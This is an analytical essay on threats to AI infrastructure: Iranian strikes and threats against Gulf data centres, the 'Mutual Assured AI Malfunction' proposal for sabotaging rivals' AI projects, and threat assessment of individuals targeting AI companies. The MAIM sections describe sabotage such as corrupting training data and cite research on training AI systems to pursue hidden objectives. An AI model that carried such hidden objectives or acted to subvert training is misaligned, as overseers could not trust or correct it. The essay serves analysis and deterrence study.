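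Johnson writes that Rezaei also promised that Iran would stop observing geographic limits if the bombing resumed. If that paraphrase is accurate, TMZ's version is a little less far-fetched. But Johnson also places the threatened data centres in the Gulf, and according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026), Rezaei did not identify any facility on American soil.

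A change of three or four words in a news report can change the whole assessment. Iran has repeatedly hit buildings across the Gulf with drones and missiles. It would need agents in the country, hackers or some other method to attack a data centre in Ohio, and its record in Bahrain would be little help in judging whether it could succeed. An American operator who read only TMZ might pay for guards it didn't need, while an operator in Abu Dhabi might wrongly conclude that the threat was aimed at somebody else. After TMZ posted its clip, Americans who disliked data centres jokingly suggested local ones for Iran to attack. The best protection against such mistakes is to find the recording or a full transcript before assessing the threat.

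Rezaei's condition is also unclear. He said Iran would act if Washington resumed military action, but IBTimes UK reports that American forces had continued to strike Iranian targets occasionally, in operations Washington called limited or defensive. Rezaei evidently did not think those strikes had restarted the war, and he did not say how many more would. Trump had said earlier in November that a return to war was "highly unlikely" if negotiations kept making progress.

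His prediction about the effects of an attack is much less plausible than the threat. CNN asked about half a dozen analysts whether attacks on Gulf data centres could cause a crisis worse than that of 1929. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, they said that widespread and sustained attacks could seriously hurt the region's economies but would spare the American economy. The six Gulf states have about 115 data centres, and companies can move much of their work elsewhere. His exaggeration doesn't show that he is bluffing, because someone who wildly overestimates what an attack would achieve may be more willing to order it.

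Iran has also threatened the cables that connect these data centres. EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán. Je hrozba reálná?* reports that in May Iran suggested charging the largest technology companies for using undersea cables, and state-linked media threatened to disrupt traffic if the companies did not pay. In November, shipping sources said that several Iranian vessels had anchored near a cable route in the Gulf. They might have been there to cut a cable, to frighten the companies, or just to wait. Cables through the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1 per cent of the world's international bandwidth, so cutting them would mostly hurt the Gulf.

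### Why Iran attacked data centres

RUSI's researchers think it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit buildings that large. They suggest three possible motives, which could all apply at once.

One possible purpose is to impose economic costs. The Gulf states have spent years presenting themselves as peaceful places to invest, and American technology companies drive much of the growth in the American stock market. Rezaei's talk of families losing their investments fits this purpose closely. However, he took office five months after the March attacks, so his words are weak evidence of what the people who ordered the attacks were thinking.

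Another possible aim is to damage, or learn about, American and Israeli military computing. Amazon has contracts with both countries' armed forces, and the IRGC said the March attacks were meant to identify how these facilities supported the enemy. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either military was using the buildings it hit, so Iran could not have been confident of any military effect. The IRGC again cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence after the July attack. This reason may be sincere, but it also helps Iran defend the attacks as lawful, because a data centre can be a lawful target only if it serves a military, and then only in some circumstances.

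RUSI's remaining suggestion is that Iran wanted to cause disruption. The March attacks interrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing apps for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal, which made ordinary people feel the effects of the war. But this doesn't prove that Iran intended the disruption, because the attacks could have had another aim.

Amazon had moved its operations off the Bahrain site in April, so the second attack there, in July, could do little to disrupt military computing or banks. It could still destroy expensive equipment, embarrass Bahrain and show that Iran would retaliate for Darkhovin. That favours cost and signalling over the other explanations, at least for July. The main doubt is whether Iran knew or believed that the site was largely out of use.

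Whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander chose the March targets matters a good deal for judging later threats, though RUSI says it is largely irrelevant to the strategic questions. If local commanders choose targets themselves, a promise or threat from Rezaei is a less reliable guide to what will happen, and data centres might be attacked even when Tehran wants restraint.

### Whether Iran frightened investors

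Soliman argues that the March attacks were meant to make investors hesitate and that they failed. Gulf governments provide much of the money themselves and can wait decades for a return. The region still has cheap energy and is close to customers in South Asia and East Africa. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. RUSI and Fortune (2026) also concluded in March that the region's main attractions remained.

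This is good evidence that the big government-backed projects were not collapsing in May, but weaker evidence that nobody was frightened, because an ambassador has every reason to sound confident and a company that drops a plan seldom announces it. Soliman himself says that some American companies were waiting to see what happened. He wrote before the July attack and the reports of permanent data loss.

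Later evidence is less reassuring. According to am730's *伊朗局勢｜戰火延燒AI基建 數據中心成襲擊目標*, Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead with projects and some insurers were refusing certain risks. Herald Business' *Nvidia, Amazon among US tech firms targeted* reported that experts expected insurance premiums in the region to rise. Johnson says Abu Dhabi is reportedly splitting the Stargate campus into smaller sites across the country. If true, that would be an expensive change to a project that officially had not been affected.

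An attack or threat can affect investors without driving them away. Suppose the owners of a $30 billion campus see a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that destroys a tenth of it. Their expected loss is 0.05 × $3 billion, or $150 million a year, which is 0.5 per cent of the investment. An investor who needs a return of 8 per cent will still build if they expect 12 per cent before accounting for that loss, but not if they expect 8.3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how the largest projects can continue while less profitable ones disappear.

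It is also hard to say how much of this is intimidation. Macejak's clients were reacting to missiles hitting a data centre as well as to Iranian officials' speeches, among other recent events. To measure the effect of the threats alone, a researcher would need to look for changes in insurance prices or lending terms after a threat but before any further attack. The days after the Stargate video and after Rezaei's interview would be good periods to study.

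Soliman's argument also depends on whom Iran wanted to frighten. If Iran was trying to scare investors away from the Gulf, it has probably had slight success but has failed to stop the largest projects. If it mainly wanted Washington to stop bombing, the value of new data-centre contracts doesn't show whether the threats worked.

### Judging each threat

Iran attacked Amazon again after publishing its March list of 29 facilities, so the list as a whole was not an empty threat. But a site's presence on such a long list is weak evidence that Iran will attack that site. If Iran later hit two of the 29, for example, a site picked at random had about a 7 per cent chance of being one of them. So far Iran has mostly returned to Amazon. Confirmed attacks on Google's or Microsoft's sites would suggest that it was working through the list.

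The 31 March warning to 18 companies was probably serious, at least for Oracle. The evidence for this is that the IRGC named the building before Dubai admitted that debris had fallen there. The case would be much weaker if evidence showed that the intercepted weapon was heading somewhere else.

Nobody can yet say whether the Stargate threat was a bluff. It was certainly a signal to Washington, and it may have frightened investors. If independent observers confirmed that American forces had destroyed a working power plant, and Iran then did not attack Stargate or similar sites for several months, a bluff would become much more likely. Evidence that Iran had already fired at the campus and missed would show that the threat was not a bluff.

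If Iranian media were truthful about why the IRGC attacked Amazon in July, Tehran's warning about its nuclear sites was serious. Some doubt remains because the IRGC also said it attacked Amazon for serving American military intelligence. Orders showing that the IRGC had planned the attack before 19 July would mean that it used Darkhovin as an excuse.

Rezaei's threat deserves to be taken seriously, though his forecast of an American collapse does not. Iran attacked data centres during both of the sustained American bombing campaigns of 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75 per cent. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that Iran would attack at least one Gulf data centre if such a campaign resumed, but two cases from the same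 war are very little evidence.

The chance that Iran would attack one of the unfinished American sites that Rezaei described is lower, perhaps one in three, because its known attacks have been on completed Amazon sites. That estimate would rise if Iran issued launch orders or moved drones into range of a construction site, or if other senior officials repeated the threat in the same terms. The best evidence that Rezaei had been bluffing would be a long American bombing campaign during which Iran had plenty of drones but attacked no data centres.

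## Threats of secret sabotage between rival AI powers

Iran could publish satellite pictures of the Stargate campus without making it any harder to hit. But if a government describes a flaw it has found in the software controlling a rival's cooling system, the rival's engineers will fix it. Keeping quiet leaves the rival unaware that there is anything to fear.

### The disclosure problem

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls methods like this "clandestine capabilities" because, unlike tanks, they may stop working once an enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans took years to recover even part of the capability they had lost.

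A government could claim that it can shut down a rival's AI system but not explain how. The rival would probably not believe it, since a government with no such ability could make the same claim. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also give the rival's engineers something to investigate.

In an invented example, a government has a secret method for disabling a rival's AI project, and the method works 80 per cent of the time. If the government says nothing, there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will start the project, and so a 12 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the project starts and sabotage fails to stop it. Revealing the method cuts the chance that the rival will start to 40 per cent. But if the rival then fixes the flaw the method exploits, and the method works only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of an unstopped project rises to 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9).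 Revealing the method lowers this risk only if the method still works more than 70 per cent of the time afterwards. A government might accept some extra risk because it would rather deter the project than have to attack it.

In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they may be able to replace it and when the rival might struggle to counter it. In an example from their earlier article, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

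Governments can threaten a rival's chip supply more openly than its software, because engineers can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, but a country that depends on a foreign chip factory may need years to build its own. Public threats probably give a misleading picture of what states can do, because they leave out the methods a rival could easily counter.

In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) replied to Green and Long that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked but feeding them false technical details. This is harder with sabotage, because engineers whose cooling system has just failed know where to start looking. Holmes also pointed out that a very secret weapon may fail because its users have never practised with it under realistic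 conditions. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), another reply, dealt with the risk that the technology itself will spread. Malicious software clearly carries this risk, because a victim who recovers the program may be able to reuse it.

A state may also reveal a capability in order to make its rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how disclosures can provoke a competitor into paying for defences against something it only partly understands. A dramatic demonstration may therefore show little about how the state would attack.

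Deterrence can work by *punishment*, threatening to hurt the other side if it acts, or by *denial*, convincing it that the action will fail. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (2023) argues that punishment, which strategists borrowed from nuclear deterrence, suits cyberspace badly, but that some of the scepticism about cyber deterrence is misplaced. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) adds that great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular situations. If so, demanding that a rival leave a power grid alone is more promising than demanding that it not build very advanced AI.

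### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks). They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

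Hendrycks and colleagues list possible attacks in order of escalation, from spying to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The list continues with open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but that keeping it stable would take deliberate work.

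MAIM can keep the peace only if six premises are true: a bid for AI dominance endangers rivals, they can detect it, they can disable it, the resulting delay lasts long enough to matter, the country making the bid believes the threat, and any escalation stays tolerable. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all six being true would be only about 26 per cent.

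Someone who thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a poor theory of peace can still worry a great deal about sabotage. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks it has detected a bid for dominance, or because it overestimates how much damage it can do.

### Whether a bid for dominance endangers rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might find an enemy's hidden submarines or produce a missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. Rivals would also be in danger if the country that built the AI lost control of it.

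In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

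Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI systems took over AI research completely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If research then went ten times faster, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary progress. This answers the point about small leads well, but it answers Fearon less well, because five years of extra research doesn't build five years' worth of submarine detectors.

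Predicting an attack depends on knowing what governments believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which studies how a leading AI state might avert a preventive conflict, suggests that security officials may worry more about AI dominance as the technology advances, even if nobody knows whether it is possible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive attack less likely.

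### Whether rivals could detect it

Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are designing a new AI system or answering customers' questions. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Counting chips can also lead a rival to raise false alarms or miss real advances. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance. A better algorithm might produce an unexpected leap, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a cheap and powerful model in January 2025. Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to respond, that development spread over many laboratories is hard to watch, and that the spying itself could provoke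 a crisis.

Small chances of error add up over repeated reviews, as they do when an attacker launches many drones. If an intelligence agency reviews the evidence every three months and wrongly sees a bid for dominance 5 per cent of the time, it has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years, assuming its errors are independent. A sensible government would want more than one alarming report before attacking, but a fast-moving project might not leave time to wait for a second.

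Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that MAIM doesn't create this risk. Poor visibility is still a problem for MAIM, since states that can't see each other's projects will sometimes sabotage the wrong ones.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) concentrates on red lines, the points at which the government making the threat promises to act. David Abecassis wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this may be too late, because superintelligence could follow too quickly for anyone to react. Companies will also hand research over to AI gradually, so a rival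 may never be able to identify a day when they crossed the line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this handover are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. But the comparison is limited, because everyone would notice an attack that blacked out half of America, while people outside an AI company might not notice when its staff handed the research over to AI.

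Inspections would help with detection, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to allow them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspections. It would have to threaten other things its rival values, such as ordinary data centres, which looks more like blackmail.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will be harmful. Recent work on checking the location of chips and using AI to inspect data centres is early but promising, according to Hendrycks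 and Khoja.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project for long

In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and Khoja make a fairly strong case that AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. They estimate that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

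Abecassis accepts that sabotage could slow a project but doubts that it could stop one. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and return to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI companies use different kinds of hardware in different places, so one program would be unlikely to reach all of it before engineers switched off the power.

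There is little evidence on subtler sabotage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established". Other forms of sabotage, such as making training slower or less effective, might be easier than implanting hidden objectives. Cutting the power to a data centre requires no new science, but the operator would certainly notice.

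A short delay may not matter much unless the saboteur is close behind. Suppose that each attack sets a project back by three months and the saboteur manages one attack a year. The project then makes nine months of progress every year, so five years of work takes six years and eight months. Stopping it completely would take four successful attacks a year. Each attack also gives the engineers a chance to find and repair a flaw, so the saboteur has to keep finding new ones. But if the saboteur is only six months behind, two attacks could be enough to catch up, provided that nobody sabotages the saboteur's project in return.

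Abecassis has also watched war games in which the teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. He says the sabotage did not stop AI development in any of the few games he had seen. The results also depend on what a game's designers assume about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about a real conflict.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that abandons its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 2 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Even if sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. The project is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage reaches 98 per cent. Adding a further loss of 20 as punishment whenever sabotage succeeds would turn the expected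 gain of 8 into an expected loss of 10. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats of wider attacks, which are much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a rival pressed on. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest kinds of research and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the rival still rejected inspections and strengthened its defences, others would know that its intentions were hostile. The first two benefits are plausible, but they are much smaller than the one the 2025 paper described, a stalemate that might postpone superintelligence. The inference about intentions is weak because the same paper urges companies to protect their models from terrorists, and better security keeps out both terrorists and foreign governments.

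### Whether the target would believe the threat

A nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, but a country that waits for its rival to achieve AI dominance may be too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why this matters. Let *G* be what a government would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, *D* the damage if the enemy retaliates, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. If the strike has a probability *p* of destroying the enemy's weapons first, it is worth making only when:

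*pG* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > 0

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a government that is 90 per cent sure of success will strike for any gain above about 12. If it is only 10 per cent sure, the gain has to exceed 910, so it would almost never strike. The model assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate everyone else, so the loser could not retaliate afterwards.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking early. That makes the threat harder to believe, because the government making it has to risk a war while the danger is still uncertain and while it still has a lot to lose.

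Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the target could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might take a Chinese threat of sabotage for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney also note that most governments see training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

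Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They also say that MAIM would work even if nobody could trace an attack, since the risk of sabotage would deter rivals no matter who was responsible. However, the 2025 paper recommends cyberattacks partly because training often goes wrong anyway, which gives the saboteur cover. A company that blames a failed training run on a software bug is delayed but learns nothing about its rival's determination. If it realises the failure was sabotage, it may be more afraid, but it will also look for the flaw that allowed it and want to retaliate.

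A government that makes a threat in secret won't disappoint its public by backing down, so whether it carries out the threat will depend mostly on how much it fears the rival's project.

### Whether escalation would stay tolerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, so nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in any race to superintelligence, countries would be tempted to attack each other's projects, and that an agreed order of escalation would make those attacks less dangerous.

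But rivals may disagree about how serious an attack is. The 2025 paper ranks a cyberattack on a power plant below a missile strike on a data centre. A power plant may also supply hospitals and homes, and the United States has reserved the right to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Washington might see the attack as one of the most serious possible, even if the saboteur considers it a moderate step.

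Arnold worries that each side might attack early because it expects the other to do so. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if its AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. If they are right, threats of sabotage will become more believable as the time left to negotiate runs out.

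### Proposals and government threats

MAIM is a proposal by three authors who command no armed forces, so it is not a public threat. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting how states will behave or recommending it. People can easily mistake either for a threat. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote in *TIME* that countries in a treaty against advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His recommendation was not evidence that any government intended to do so.

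There is little sign that any government has publicly adopted MAIM. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. When Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea that September, they named no government that had made such a threat, although an example would have helped their case. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were still discussing preventive attacks on AI projects as a possibility. Iran did threaten Gulf data centres, but to deter American attacks, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A less prominent or more recent statement may exist, so an analyst should check the official record before treating the threat as purely theoretical.

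A government can be a threat to rivals' AI projects even if it has never threatened to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Some governments may therefore already be able to sabotage foreign AI projects without having decided whether or when to do it.

### What an analyst could observe

A red line would be most informative if a head of government announced it and tied it to something outsiders could check, such as a data centre above a certain size. That would make backing down more embarrassing and show that the government had thought about when to act, though not that sabotage would work. A warning against "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be much less informative, since people disagree about what the term means, and even Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as too empty to be a useful threshold. An analyst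 should also ask how the government would know that a rival had crossed the line. If it has no way of knowing, it may not have planned seriously for an attack.

A government might show its general ability by shutting down a mock data centre in an exercise or by disrupting some other well-defended system. This would be good evidence of skill, but not of access to a particular company's network. The absence of a demonstration is very weak evidence that a government lacks the ability. Suppose 80 per cent of governments capable of serious sabotage never give a demonstration, compared with 95 per cent of those that aren't capable. An analyst who initially thought a government was 50 per cent likely to be capable should lower that estimate only to about 46 per cent after seeing no demonstration.

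Private warnings can be more specific than public ones. An official could name the project and set a deadline, and the rival could give way without public embarrassment. The official might also produce a stolen document to prove that spies had got inside the company. But copying files is easier than damaging a training run without anyone noticing, and revealing the document would prompt the company to search for the leak. Outsiders would probably learn of a private warning only if someone disclosed it. A company that suddenly halts a project might be responding to a warning, but it might also have run out of money or found a fault.

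Investigators might also find intruders in a company's network. Spies and saboteurs often break in the same way, so what they do once inside is a better clue to their purpose. Someone copying research papers is probably spying. Hidden code that could switch off the cooling for the company's computers would be much stronger evidence that a government was preparing an attack, although the government might never have decided to carry it out. Once engineers had removed the code, that government would have to find another way in.

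## Individuals who make threats and individuals who carry out attacks

Threat assessors distinguish between *making* a threat, which means saying that one will cause harm, and *posing* a threat, which means preparing or being ready to attack. They do so because a government can be ready to sabotage a rival's AI project, or an individual to burn down an office, without having threatened to.

Making a threat and posing one don't always go together. The two people who threatened to blow up a South Korean department store told police it was a prank, and if that was true, they posed no threat. Whoever shot at the Indianapolis councillor's home clearly posed a threat, but the note on the doorstep came with the attack and so gave no advance warning.

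### Whether attackers threaten first

Most people who attack public figures don't seem to warn them. *Communication-Based Research Related to Threats and Ensuing Behavior* (O'Hair, Bernard and Roper, 2011) cites 1998 work by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who found that few assassins and other attackers sent a direct threat to their target or the police. But as many as two-thirds spoke or wrote about their intentions to others, such as relatives, friends or colleagues. Threat assessors call this *leakage*. A person may now tell a chatbot instead, as the man near Seoul did.

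A security team that reads only the messages addressed to its chief executive will therefore miss most of the people who go on to attack him. The two-thirds figure probably overstates how many attackers somebody could have stopped. Some wrote about their plans in private journals, which police tend to find only after an attack. A friend who hears a violent remark may take it for a joke or not know whom to tell.

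Fein and Vossekuil found that few attackers make direct threats, but this doesn't make an open threat reassuring, as some people think, because hardly anyone else makes one either. If, to invent some figures, one attacker in 10 had threatened the target and only one other person in 100,000 had, then someone who made a threat would be far more dangerous than a random member of the public, even though most attackers would give no warning. The finding therefore doesn't support the saying by the English clergyman Charles Caleb Colton, which O'Hair and colleagues quote at the start of their work, that the people who threaten most loudly do the least.

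Research that starts with known attackers can show how many of them talked about attacking beforehand, but not how many people who talk about attacking go on to do it. To find that out, researchers would have to follow everyone who said such things, including the many who did nothing. This is hard, partly because police step in when they are worried, and nobody can then tell what the person would have done without their intervention.

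Hindsight also makes warning signs seem more useful than they are. After an attack, detectives interview the attacker's friends and read his messages, and usually find something odd. Nobody does the same for his harmless neighbours. If most of them had also quarrelled with an employer and bought petrol that month, those facts would be useless as warnings, but a checklist based on attackers' histories would still include them. So a checklist that fits nine out of ten known attackers may fail to identify the next one. Assessors need to test it on people whose future they don't yet know.

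### Who is threatening whom

Bulling and Scalora (2013), in *Threat Assessment Glossary*, describe an "intimacy effect", in which people are more likely to carry out a threat the closer their relationship with the target. A threat to an engineer from her former husband therefore deserves more weight than the same words from a stranger who saw her give a talk. The former husband probably knows where she lives and works, and his quarrel is with her in particular, while the stranger might be just as angry with any other AI company.

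Closeness here depends on how the threatener sees the relationship, which may be imaginary. A man who believes that a chief executive he has never met is sending him private messages may resemble the former husband more than the stranger. The definition doesn't specify how large the effect is, so an assessor can use it to decide which of two threats to look into first, but not to estimate the probability of either.

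The intimacy effect also means that findings about one kind of target may not apply to another. Fein and Vossekuil's work is a better guide to threats against a famous chief executive than to threats between colleagues at a data centre, because colleagues know each other and the one making the threat may already have a pass to the building.

Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, who write about threat management for the police, divide people into "hunters", who intend violence and behave accordingly, and "howlers", who make threatening or bizarre contact but never intend to attack. Bulling and Scalora list 16 types of howler, several of which could easily appear in disputes over AI. "Copycat" howlers react to news of other threats or attacks, so a burst of threats after a well-publicised attack doesn't necessarily mean that more people are planning one. "Dirty-trickster" howlers want somebody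 else to be blamed. While it was unclear whether the death threat in Marshall, Michigan, came from a supporter or an opponent of data centres, an assessor would have had to consider that a supporter might have sent it to discredit the opponents.

The list is a useful reminder of how many reasons people have for making threats, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular threat. A howler is by definition someone who never intends to attack, so an assessor who calls a person a howler has already assumed that the person doesn't intend to attack. People also change, and the man who plotted against Amazon's data centres might well have passed for a howler when he started posting.

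### What assessors look for

In Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, Weston and Calhoun describe a path to violence with six steps: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach, and attack. For example, a translator might blame an AI company for the loss of his work (grievance) and decide that only violence will put things right (ideation). He finds out when the company's office is empty (research and planning), buys petrol (preparation), climbs the fence (breach) and starts a fire (attack). He can take all six steps without threatening anybody. An assessor therefore tries to work out how far along the path someone has gone, which may have little to do with how violent his language is.

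Most of the early steps towards an attack are legal, since anyone may buy petrol or visit a shooting range. Weston and Calhoun argue that context can make such behaviour worrying, for example when somebody with a grudge uses a photograph of the person he resents for target practice. They want people to report only behaviour that somebody has observed, and only if it concerns an identifiable target or type of target. A single report may mean nothing until an assessor combines it with others.

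Bulling and Scalora also define several warning behaviours described by the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy. *Fixation* is an extreme preoccupation with a person, an activity or an idea. It can be healthy, as in a parent's love for a child, but is more worrying when it centres on a grievance or a public figure. *Identification* means seeing violence as necessary or useful and showing this, for instance by reading about earlier attackers or collecting weapons. An *energy burst* is a rise in the intensity or variety of a person's warning behaviours, usually just before an attack. An assessor can recognise one only by knowing how the person normally behaves, so cannot identify one from a stranger's first email. Meloy also lists a direct threat to the target or the police, but only as one of several warning signs.

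Another method is to ask how the situation looks to the person himself. Assessors ask whether he feels that violence is justified, whether he thinks he has any alternative, how much the consequences matter to him, and whether he is able to do it. They abbreviate these questions to JACA, for justification, alternatives, consequences and ability. Someone who sees no alternative has what they call a last-resort outlook. An opponent of a data centre who is preparing a speech for next month's council meeting evidently still thinks that talking might work. If he says instead that the meetings are a waste of time, he may be losing faith in peaceful methods, or he may just be frustrated with the meetings.

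Sudden changes can also be a sign that someone may carry out an attack. Weston and Calhoun mention losing a job, a partner or a home, saying goodbye to people, and giving away treasured possessions. Jobs and close relationships often hold people back from violence, and losing one can lead to losing others. A man who loses his job may then lose his flat and lose touch with his friends. But many people who give away furniture after losing a job do so because they are moving somewhere cheaper.

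Anger by itself is a poor guide to whether someone will carry out a threat. O'Hair and colleagues point out that people who display anger aren't necessarily violent, and that an outburst may even relieve the feeling. Anger is probably more useful for predicting a spontaneous fight than an attack planned for weeks, since the attacker may be calm by then.

Managers are often badly placed to notice any of this. Weston and Calhoun recommend training maintenance workers, delivery drivers and support staff, who see more of the daily activity, and giving them a way to report what they notice at any hour. In recent cases involving AI companies, some of the people who noticed something were outside the company.

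### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared for its employees' safety. In an internal message quoted by Garry's List, a political blog hostile to activists who warn of disaster from AI, the company said that a man from the protest group Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had previously been on site in San Francisco.

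OpenAI therefore had a name, a report that he wanted to hurt people, and a record of his earlier visits. Those visits would be worrying if he had gone alone to study the entrances, but much less so if he had stood outside with a placard. It isn't clear from the quoted message which he did, or how OpenAI had learned that he wanted to hurt people. If he had told somebody who then warned the company, that was leakage. Leakage would have justified a short lockdown, which does little harm if the warning is wrong, but it would not have been nearly enough to conclude that he would probably attack.

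Fortune (2026) reported the following April that he was still missing. Stop AI said it had removed him from the group in 2025 and had always been nonviolent. The lockdown may have deterred him, or he may never have meant to attack.

Expelling a member who seems dangerous protects the rest of a group, but it can also cut him off from people who might calm him down or notice that he is getting worse. Bulling and Scalora describe a similar dilemma for threat managers, whose disciplinary measures may protect a target but harm the well-being of the person they are trying to steer away from violence.

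### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, according to the FBI, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's two neighbouring houses in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported any injuries. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), says that Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

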